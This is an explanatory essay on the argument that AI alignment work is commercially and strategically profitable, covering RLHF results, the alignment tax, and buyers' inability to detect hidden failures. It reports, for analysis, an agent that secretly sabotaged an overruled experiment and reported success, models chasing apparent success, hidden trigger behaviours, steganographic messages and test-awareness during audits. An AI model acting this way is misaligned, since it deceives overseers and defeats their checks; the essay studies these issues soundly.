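# Alignment research as a commercial and national-security advantage: the tech-right argument and its critics

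## The argument and the people who make it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. People in Washington usually treat it as part of "safety", which some policymakers and investors take to mean compliance work, slower releases and market share lost to competitors who skip it. Since early 2025 a handful of writers on or near the American tech right have argued instead that alignment makes AI more useful, so companies and governments have reason to pay for it, and that the United States will do better against China by investing in it. On the boldest reading of their argument, no law needs to compel the work, because buyers will reward it.

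### The setting

"Tech right" is a loose label for writers, investors and officials on the American right who favour fast AI development and light regulation. The term seems to come from Hanania's *Understanding the Tech Right*, a 2023 post about the rightward turn of figures such as Elon Musk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the investor David Sacks. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) explains that the shift surprised people because Silicon Valley had sent 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since about 2000. Andreessen set out the outlook in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he blamed regulation for stagnation and held that developing technology faster, especially AI, was the only viable way forward.

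This group shares Donald Trump's coalition with populists, some of whom dislike it intensely. According to Walter Russell Mead of the Hudson Institute, Vice President JD Vance called himself "a proud member" of both camps in a March 2025 speech at a summit of Andreessen's firm. The alliance has lasted longer than many expected, and Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, still found it "remarkably durable" in September 2026.

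Two events in January 2025 gave the alignment argument its opening. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones and reportedly cost a tiny fraction as much. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. American technology companies had long cited China when they argued against regulation, and after R1 they could point to a specific Chinese product. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the earlier example of Mark Zuckerberg, who warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would leave the country behind.

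On 11 February, Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. Near the end, he acknowledged that not all safety concerns disappear, but said the priority had to be the opportunity, according to a tidied transcript that circulates online (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*).

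Sacks, whom Trump had made his AI czar, pressed the point about incumbents much harder. In an October 2025 post, he accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or one firm in it, uses rules for its own advantage. Eleven months later, after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off new calls for AI legislation, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the departure (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The CBS News headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* sums up his alternative.

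That view concerns who should be responsible for safety, but neither it nor Vance's speech explains why developers would do the work. Two weeks after Paris, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, offered a reason in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025). He accepted Sacks's premise that nobody could halt AI development, but disputed the assumption, shared by Sacks's side and its opponents, that safety slows a developer down.

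### Four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Alignment makes AI more useful.
2. Buyers and governments notice.
3. They pay for it, so developers who do the work gain on those who do not.
4. The work they pay for also covers the most dangerous failures.

The argument begins with an engineering claim about the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. For years people assumed that there would always be such a tax. Rosenblatt argues that it is often negative, meaning that alignment work makes a system more capable or more profitable. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The leading companies adopted RLHF because it gave them better products.

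Buyers can fairly easily see how reliable a system is, meaning how consistently it does its task correctly in ordinary use. A firm that processes invoices with AI, for example, can count the wrong ones. Alignment is harder to see because it also includes how the system behaves when nobody is watching. The same system might handle every audited batch perfectly and conceal an error in a batch that no one will open. Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, is one way to look for the difference, but few customers could do it themselves.

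Rosenblatt's argument does not require buyers to care about alignment itself. He compares alignment to the F-16, whose designers insisted on a light, agile fighter despite the military fashion of the day. Air forces around the world bought the plane because it performed well, and most had no interest in the theory behind it. The comparison applies only to alignment properties that show up in performance, not to those that stay invisible until something goes badly wrong.

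A further difficulty is who will pay for alignment research. An AI failure that injures people who never bought the product is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Similarly, when a bar plays loud music at night, the neighbours lose sleep, but the price of a beer doesn't reflect that. A published alignment method is a public good, which, like a street lamp, others can use without paying for it or using it up. Rosenblatt counts this in his favour, since the whole field advances as more organisations contribute. But it also gives any single company a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

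Most of the disagreement is about the last step, which can fail even when the other three hold. Customers might spend a lot on models that follow instructions closely and make fewer mistakes, but that money might not fund any work on detecting models that behave well only until they have a chance to misbehave.

| Step | What has to be true | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment makes AI more useful | The gains come from alignment work and exceed its costs | "How alignment work can make a product better" |
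| Buyers and governments notice | They can tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned | "What customers pay for and what they cannot see"; "Government and the military as buyers of alignment" |
| They pay for it | The reward is large enough, and rivals' speed does not cancel it | "Government and the military as buyers of alignment"; "Whether rivalry with China favours safety"; "How racing changes the choice to spend on safety" |
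| The work covers the most dangerous failures | Demand extends to failures whose victims are not customers | "What customers pay for and what they cannot see"; "Losses that a company would not bear" |

"What companies have done under competition" compares the whole chain of reasoning with companies' record, and "Policies between the market and mandates" covers remedies for the steps that fail.

### Three versions of the claim

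People who agree that alignment is good for business can still want very different laws. Much of their disagreement is over mandates, which are legal duties on developers to do specified safety work, backed by penalties.

The strong version holds that markets suffice because all four steps work well enough, and soon enough, that a mandate would only add cost. Critics most like to attack this version, and it is the only one that gets from "alignment pays" to "leave it to the companies" without further argument. A single class of catastrophic failure that no buyer pays to prevent would refute it.

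In the middle version of the argument, the steps hold only partly or take effect too slowly, so government should close the gap by funding research and by choosing what it buys and on what terms, but should not impose mandates. A safety condition in a government contract does not count as a mandate here, because a company can turn the contract down. This distinction weakens as contracts grow, since a developer that cannot afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer may not feel much difference between the two.

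The weak version of the argument is only that safety and competitiveness often coincide, which implies no particular policy. Supporters of strict mandates can accept it, since it suggests that compliance will cost less than the industry fears.

### Where the main writers stand

Rosenblatt has written the most on the subject, and he holds the middle version. His company grew to more than 160 people by building AI products for clients, and it puts profits into what he calls neglected approaches to alignment, so it does the kind of research he wants the government to fund. In his February 2025 essay, he lists ten technical papers to support the opening step but concedes that "no one claims every alignment technique will yield a 'negative tax'". In the same essay, he proposes computing credits, grants and preferential contracts for firms that adopt the best alignment methods, with no penalty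 for firms that don't. He also proposes that data centres on federal land or with federal funding set aside a share of their computing power for alignment research.

In a podcast interview with City Journal (2025) that same month, he said he was "not a big fan of government involvement with anything generally" and would rather encourage private industry. He then suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might eventually put hundreds of millions or billions of dollars into the field. If alignment research pays for itself, it is not obvious why it would need a subsidy. His answer was that nobody knows beforehand which research direction will work, so companies pass over ambitious projects even though the successful ones return far more than cautious work does. This is a respectable reason for public funding, but in giving it he concedes that the market underfunds such research.

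The interviewer, Jordan McGillis, then asked how a firm would prove to the officials who control the funding that it was really working on alignment. Rosenblatt called it a great question and said it probably needed more thought. It does, because a subsidy for alignment needs a test that separates alignment research from relabeled product development. That test becomes harder to write the more closely the two overlap, as Rosenblatt says they do.

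His other articles lean the same way. In *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the time of Trump's return to office, he called for a "Manhattan Project" for alignment and wrote that scattered private efforts were not enough. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a post for the AI safety community on the forum LessWrong, uses solar and wind power as its analogy instead of the fighter jet. The post says these became cheap through deliberate research, policy support and scale, so the analogy includes a role for the state.

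His firmest statement came in December 2025, in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed written with his colleague Cameron Berg. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) wrote that "private labs optimize for commercial performance, which means critical security challenges go unsolved". For commercial customers, this directly contradicts the last of the four steps. They propose direct federal funding, plus Defense Department contracts that require companies to spend computing resources on problems such as interpretability, shutdown procedures that a model cannot get around, and sleeper agents (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). Ten months earlier, Rosenblatt had wanted contracts only to favour firms that did such work. Requiring it in major contracts is close to the limit of what the middle version of the argument can support.

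Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, relies more on competition itself. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has created "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools", and points to automated audits in which most of the major developers improved during 2025. His argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that a society learns what is safe by trying things and correcting its mistakes, with each correction making the next one easier. On this view, stopping would mean losing the knowledge that safety depends on.

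Rinehart does not go as far as the strong version. He calls alignment "hard and incomplete", leaves open whether correction can keep up with capability, and sees no guarantee that the trend will survive the next big jump. His essay takes no position on mandates. It supports the weak version and adds a cause: competition has produced some alignment and may continue to do so.

Samuel Hammond is chief economist and head of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank close to the tech right. The foundation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026) lists his recent work on export controls, China's industrial policy for AI, and AI consciousness. These topics are not enough to attribute any of the three versions of the argument to him.

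Dean Ball has come closest to power. He began as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where, according to Ball's *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. He left after five months and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Dina (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, that OpenAI had hired him to lead a new policy team, and he joined in July. He told The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he could not think clearly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, without working inside one. Readers should know who employs him, although he has kept the right to publish his own opinions, and Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*,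 carries a note that the views are his and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Ball calls himself a "regulation sceptic". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, he said his main worry was path dependency, meaning that a law written before anyone understands the technology well enough to govern it could lock in a bad arrangement. This worry has little to do with whether markets will pay for alignment. He strongly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, when it was introduced, but only moderately by the end. A year later he supported its narrower successor, SB 53, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model had shown him how fast capabilities were about to grow. He thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity, but he holds companies responsible for mitigating well-understood harms.

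By May 2026 he was warning, with a co-author from the other party, that the country "lacks a strong plan" against AI's dangers (Ball 2026, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*). All of this is consistent with the weak version but hard to reconcile with the strong one, because a writer who expected the market to deal with the danger would have had no reason to back SB 53.

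## How alignment work can make a product better

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, which is different from following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, which is a plausible way to continue a page of writing exercises but useless to a customer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the InstructGPT models, which are still the best evidence for the argument's first step, that alignment makes AI more useful.

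### How RLHF works

The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers, then went through four stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts so that it learned to imitate such answers.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them.
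3. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any answer a score that predicts how much a contractor would like it.
4. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last stage, developers search for the model settings θ that maximise E[r(x, a)], the average score r that the reward model gives when a model with settings θ responds to a prompt x with an answer a. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard to maximise this score will find answers that the reward model overrates.

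The reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement. It was about 70 percent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues also admit that they aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. People tend to like flattery, so training a model on their preferences can teach it sycophancy (see "What customers pay for and what they cannot see").

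### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2022

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41 percent of the time.

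The final RLHF run on the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. For a developer who wanted happier customers, RLHF worked better than building a model a hundred times larger. This largely explains why a method built for alignment became standard in commercial chatbots.

However, a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following bad ones. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

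RLHF also came with an alignment tax, lowering scores on tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. The team repaired most of the damage by mixing some of the original pretraining into the RLHF stage, but reading comprehension and translation still lagged behind GPT-3. Customers could still like the product far more because they rarely asked for the things it had become worse at. About 57 percent of their prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent for the classification and question answering that benchmarks usually test. The size of the tax, and even whether there is one, therefore depends on which tasks one counts.

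A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the tax depended on model size. RLHF badly hurt the scores of small models. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompt had no worked examples and made no difference when it had a few. It also improved the programming of models already trained on code. The year before, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had similarly found that milder alignment methods did no harm to large models. The 2022 paper concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training.

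The models were trained to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals conflicted. A reward model trained only to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at picking out harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. Language models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Training on both kinds of data produced a model that was very helpful and much less harmful, and larger models handled the mixture better. Because these gains came from training for both goals together, they do not establish that harmlessness training would pay for itself if a company could sell helpfulness alone.

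### What the tax looks like in reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models are a harder test of the claim that AI can be made safer without becoming less capable, because safety training can disrupt the reasoning that makes them perform well.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took an open 32-billion-parameter model whose reasoning training had raised its share of harmful answers from 17 to 60 percent, and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals. Short refusals almost eliminated the harmful answers but cut average accuracy on maths and science tests by nearly half, to below its level before the reasoning training. Refusals with long reasoning lowered accuracy by only seven points but left about half of the harmful answers. On another model, the long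 refusals lowered the score on a science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

The authors thought the trade-off looked unavoidable. That was too strong a conclusion to draw from one simple recipe, and later work has done much better. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

T = max(0, J(before) − J(after)),

where J is the model's average score on reasoning tasks. On this definition the tax can never fall below zero. Anyone looking for a negative tax has to keep the plain difference, since a gain in J is exactly what the formula discards.

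Their method works inside each training step. It computes the change to the model that would most improve safety, g_s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

g_s′ = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

If the safety change doesn't conflict with reasoning, it is applied in full. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected step does not harm reasoning, and that the remaining error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

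In their tests, average capability rose slightly at 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and fell slightly at 7 billion. Rival methods usually lost more. These averages make the method look slightly better than it is. They hide the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 39.8 to 33.7 on one coding test, and they reflect some extra capability training, because the training mix included maths and coding problems. The clearest drawback, and one customers would notice long before a one-point change on a maths test, was that the safer 7-billion-parameter model refused 22 percent of harmless requests, up from about 5 percent for the original, even after training meant to prevent this.

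Developers can also intervene much earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. They tested the models on questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. With the added documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. It fell almost as far on questions that none of the documents had covered, and adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. A model that chooses well in an imagined scenario may still behave badly with real tools, but these questions at least concern deception and power-seeking, which most product safety training doesn't address. Ordinary safety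 training afterwards made the improved model slightly worse on them, which Tice and colleagues attribute to data that targets toxicity and misuse.

| Alignment training | Capability score | Safety result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusals, 32B model | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| Refusals with long working, same model | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% | Huang and colleagues |
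| SAVeR², 7B model | 65.5 → 64.8 | Average safety score 44.0 → 92.8 | Sun and colleagues |
| SAVeR², 671B model | 86.6 → 85.3 | Safe working 38.0% → 73.0% | Sun and colleagues |
| Added documents, 6.9B model | Down by at most 4 points | Misaligned choices 45% → 9% | Tice and colleagues |

The rows use different tests, so only the changes within a row are informative. They suggest that a developer with a good method can now make a model much safer with only a small loss of capability. That is encouraging, and it supports the recommendation in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness. But capability still falls slightly, and the clear cases of alignment training improving it are mostly the 2022 results, where the training taught large models to be helpful.

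All of these are open models, and most are small. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed the earlier work and found that the alignment tax tends to shrink as models grow, but that nobody had directly measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. The paper models that effort as B = aN^α, where N is model size, so effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1. In a pilot on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was below 1 both for correcting false answers (about −0.05) and for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed (0.48).

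Canale also planted a hidden behaviour with a trigger. Trainers who knew the trigger could remove the behaviour with a few hundred examples, but general safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. He makes no claim about frontier models. Still, judging the cost of alignment only from faults that developers already know how to find could be misleading.

### The ten examples

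Most of these measurements came after Rosenblatt's February 2025 essay. His two analogies, the F-16 for Washington and solar power for readers of LessWrong, imply different economics. If alignment is like the F-16, it is profitable as soon as somebody builds it properly. The price of solar power fell from about $100 a watt in the 1970s to under $0.30, but solar was a bad buy for years and needed investors who were willing to wait. The record on reasoning models looks more like solar, because the alignment tax was heavy in early 2025 and fell as researchers worked on it.

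In a footnote for the LessWrong audience, he concedes that methods like those in his list are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around oversight. The Washington version also leaves this out, and policymakers would have been better served by seeing it.

His ten papers cover a broad range of work under the word "alignment". Five concern finding and fixing mistakes: a small model that corrects a larger one's answers, a critic model from Meta, a way for a model to check its own work, and two methods that train models on critiques or step-by-step grading. Three adapt RLHF to balance several goals, limit what the model forgets, or reward accurate use of retrieved documents. One steers a model by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, and the last is a search method for planning problems.

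*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is clearly alignment research. It describes a small model trained on pairs of original and corrected answers, then used to rewrite the output of 11 other models. The 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by 24 percent on average. Helpfulness rose by 22 percent on the datasets that also measured harmlessness. The headline helpfulness gain of 69 percent comes from tests of empathy and dialogue summaries. The gains in both qualities support Rosenblatt's argument, but they don't show that the corrector would catch a model that was deliberately hiding something.

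*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an odd choice for the list because it reports a "pronounced alignment tax" in a model of 3 billion parameters. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF recovered much of the loss but gave up some of the reward. This improved the trade-off between alignment and capability without eliminating the tax.

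*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trains a model to criticise flawed solutions instead of copying good ones. With 50,000 examples and an hour of training, the method beat ordinary imitation by 4 to 10 points on average across six maths benchmarks. The other tests cover science and instruction following. Rosenblatt calls critique an "alignment-focused objective". It could become one, since people may eventually rely on models to find faults in other models' work, but the experiments he cites measure whether the model gets better at maths. I would classify this work as capability research, and most readers probably would too.

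The search method is a clearer case. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had a Google model write many candidate travel plans, score them with a program, and combine and revise the best. Its success rate on one planning benchmark rose from about 6 percent to 96 percent. Rosenblatt calls this "aligning the inference process itself", a description that would make almost any improvement in problem solving a form of alignment. The paper also tests whether models can hide a secret message in a poem or story, an ability many alignment researchers would prefer models not to have. A stronger model succeeded 87 percent of the time.

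Of the four, one is alignment work that improves the product, one reduces an alignment tax, and two are capability methods. The remaining six may be better examples, and several sound closer to *Aligner* than to travel planning. But the list as a whole supports a looser claim than the one it is meant to prove.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks labelled as safety tests measure something other than general capability. They collected chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, found the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score across models. If a benchmark follows it closely, results on that benchmark will improve whenever a company trains a bigger model, whether or not anybody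 has worked on safety. Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with the capability score, while ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68 percent.

Rosenblatt could welcome this. If alignment, as users rate it, is nearly the same as capability, it will naturally sell. But a company can then claim credit for alignment while doing only what it would have done anyway to sell more. Other kinds of alignment are less closely tied to capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and misaligned behaviour across 40 models. Three models with about the same capability scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on safety, so something other than capability must explain the differences.

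### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Some people in AI safety think the success of RLHF was bad news. It turned a text predictor into something the public would pay for, and the money and attention helped to fund larger models sooner. Ren and colleagues record a related complaint that training a model towards what people prefer makes it smarter, because people prefer smarter assistants. OpenAI's own result partly supports this, because RLHF did more for its users than a hundredfold increase in model size.

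The usual reply is that somebody would have trained models to follow instructions anyway, because a model that answers a request for a story with more requests is hard to sell. Training models to imitate contractors' answers, without a reward model, had already solved part of this problem. Ouyang and colleagues add that researchers learn which alignment methods fail by working on real products, and that several proposals for supervising systems smarter than people use RLHF as a component. They accept that their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems.

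I find the reply fairly convincing about RLHF, although nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF to see how much time was lost to it. But the reply also weakens Rosenblatt's case. If companies would have developed RLHF regardless, his best example is alignment work that needed no special encouragement, so it is weak evidence about the research he wants others to fund, which companies have so far neglected.

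### How much a company will pay for

Suppose a company spends a dollars on alignment. The work brings in extra revenue R(a), after subtracting any sales lost to the alignment tax. It also saves L(a) in losses that the company itself would have borne, such as refunds, lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The company's gain is

R(a) + L(a) − a.

If each further dollar achieves a little less than the one before, the gain is largest where

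R′(a) + L′(a) = 1.

In words, a company invests until the next dollar of alignment work returns a dollar in revenue and avoided private losses.

Early spending on RLHF brought large returns, but every leading developer made that investment long ago, so RLHF's negative alignment tax doesn't show that further spending would do as well. Work with a positive tax can still be worthwhile if it prevents problems that would cost more, although Ouyang and colleagues warn that companies may not adopt a method whose tax is high.

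A company that already uses RLHF might consider three projects, each costing $10 million (the figures are invented). Reducing made-up facts would bring in $30 million of sales, so the company would fund it. A safety method that makes the model refuse more harmless requests would lose $4 million of sales but save $16 million in expected lawsuits, so the company would fund that too. A search for hidden behaviours would bring in $1 million from a few careful buyers and save the company $3 million, so the company would reject it, even if it would prevent $100 million of harm to other people.

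## What customers pay for and what they cannot see

In that last example, the search for hidden behaviours brought in only $1 million because few buyers could tell whether a company had done it. Private customers pay for some alignment work, and they complain quickly when a product lacks it. But they can reward only what they notice, and the failures that most worry alignment researchers rarely show up in ordinary use.

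### Why businesses want reliable agents

A wrong answer from a chatbot might waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but an AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often with access to files, email or payments, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61 percent of the time; at 99.9 percent, about 95 percent of the time. Few businesses would hand over work that fails four times in ten, but many would accept one failure in twenty, so a small gain in per-step reliability can be worth a lot of money.

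*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that draws on dozens of interviews, predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious than consumers, who often know much less than the seller about what they are using. It also describes how AI companies use their own models internally, for research among other things, where there is no outside customer who could switch to a competitor.

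Customers also object when a model works against them in ways they can see. OpenAI advertised *GPT-6 Astra* as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world, so its marketing staff evidently think that alignment sells. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rougher reception in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, most of the feedback was negative because the model solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded at the launch that the company had more to do on making its models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritise it. This is roughly how the argument's second and third steps should work, although the evidence here is one newsletter writer's reading of the reaction rather than sales figures.

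### Failures that customers cannot count

Suppose an agent misreads 1 percent of a firm's invoices. After 10,000 invoices the firm has about 100 mistakes to complain about, and can easily tell the product from a rival that makes 50. Now suppose the agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 invoices. The chance that the firm sees even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or a little under 10 percent. A rival whose model was ten times safer would almost certainly look the same.

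With more invoices, the firm would eventually notice a failure that occurs at random. But a tendency might appear only in special circumstances, such as when the model objects to its instructions and has a chance to act unobserved. If those circumstances never arise in the firm's work, the firm would not discover the tendency however many invoices it had.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case of this kind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent on a fictional project, and the project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. The model substituted zeros for a file that the experiment depended on. The run finished normally, and the model reported it as successful. It disclosed the substitution only when the lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

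Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did. These rates are weak evidence of how often such interference happens in real offices, because the researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The status report is more worrying, because a manager who received it would have had no reason to complain, let alone change supplier.

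A milder problem may be much more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models often pursue apparent success at a task instead of actual success, mainly because of flaws in their training and without planning to deceive. Customers will catch some of this, but they will catch less as models get better at making their work look finished, and complaints will fall whether or not the work has improved.

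### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons" in American slang) will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average quality of the cars on sale then drops, and the price falls again.

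AI models fit the theory with one change. A developer chooses how much to spend on safety, so the market loses safer models because companies stop making them. Let buyers value a safer model at v_H and a less safe one at v_L, and let q be the share of models that are safer. If buyers cannot tell which is which, they pay the same price for both:

P = q·v_H + (1 − q)·v_L.

A developer that spends c per customer on the extra safety earns P − c, while one that skips the work earns P. The extra safety brings in no additional revenue, however much buyers would have valued it.

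In a hypothetical example, a business would pay $100,000 a year for a safer model and $80,000 for a less safe one, and the extra safety costs the seller $5,000. If half the models are safer but customers can't tell which, every seller gets $90,000, and the careful ones keep $5,000 less of it. The careful sellers then stop paying for the extra safety, and the price drops to $80,000. Each customer has lost an improvement worth $20,000 that would have cost the seller $5,000.

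A test that buyers trust can rescue this market, even if it is a poor test. Suppose safer models pass it 90 percent of the time and less safe ones 30 percent. With half the models in each group, a model that passes has a 75 percent chance of being safer, so buyers will pay $95,000 for it. A model that fails is worth $82,500 to them. The expected reward for being safer is then

(0.9 − 0.3) × ($95,000 − $82,500) = $7,500,

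which is enough to cover the $5,000. But if developers learn how to get less safe models through the test 80 percent of the time, the reward falls to about $400 and the careful sellers give up again. Safety pays only as long as the test is hard to pass without it.

The theory leaves out reputation and guarantees, both of which help buyers. A company that wants to sell to the same customers for ten years has a reputation to lose, although only failures that come to light will damage it. A confident seller could also promise compensation. But unlike Akerlof's car owners, AI developers may not know whether their own model has a dangerous tendency, and it is hard to offer a sensible guarantee against a fault they cannot measure.

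For now, buyers depend heavily on numbers that sellers publish about themselves, and these can change after the sale. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published results after launch and went on changing others. Independent audits and insurance could give buyers firmer assurance (see "Policies between the market and mandates").

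### Rinehart's race towards alignment

Rinehart's April 2026 essay makes the best case that companies are building such a test voluntarily. He was answering a man in a Chicago audience who feared that the race to release models would tempt companies to skimp on testing. Rinehart thinks the race has instead produced automated audits, which turn alignment into an engineering target. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, on finally having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that engineers can improve step by step.

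The number comes from Petri, a tool that Anthropic released for anyone to use in October 2025. An audit has three stages:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an agent that discovers wrongdoing while summarising a company's documents.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test. It plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
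3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other behaviours.

This can uncover problems that a customer would care about but never think to look for. Several models, given broad permissions, tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders, some even when the supposed offence was dumping clean water into the ocean.

The first published audit covered 111 situations. Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reported results from 181. It used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three, which makes it harder to dismiss the results as an Anthropic model grading other Anthropic models.

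| Company | October 2025 (lower scores are better) | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.15 for overall misaligned behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 joint best |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 about 0.15; the older GPT-4o above 0.4 | GPT-5.2 joint best |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both above 0.4 | Gemini 3 Pro remarked more often than its predecessor that it was in a test |
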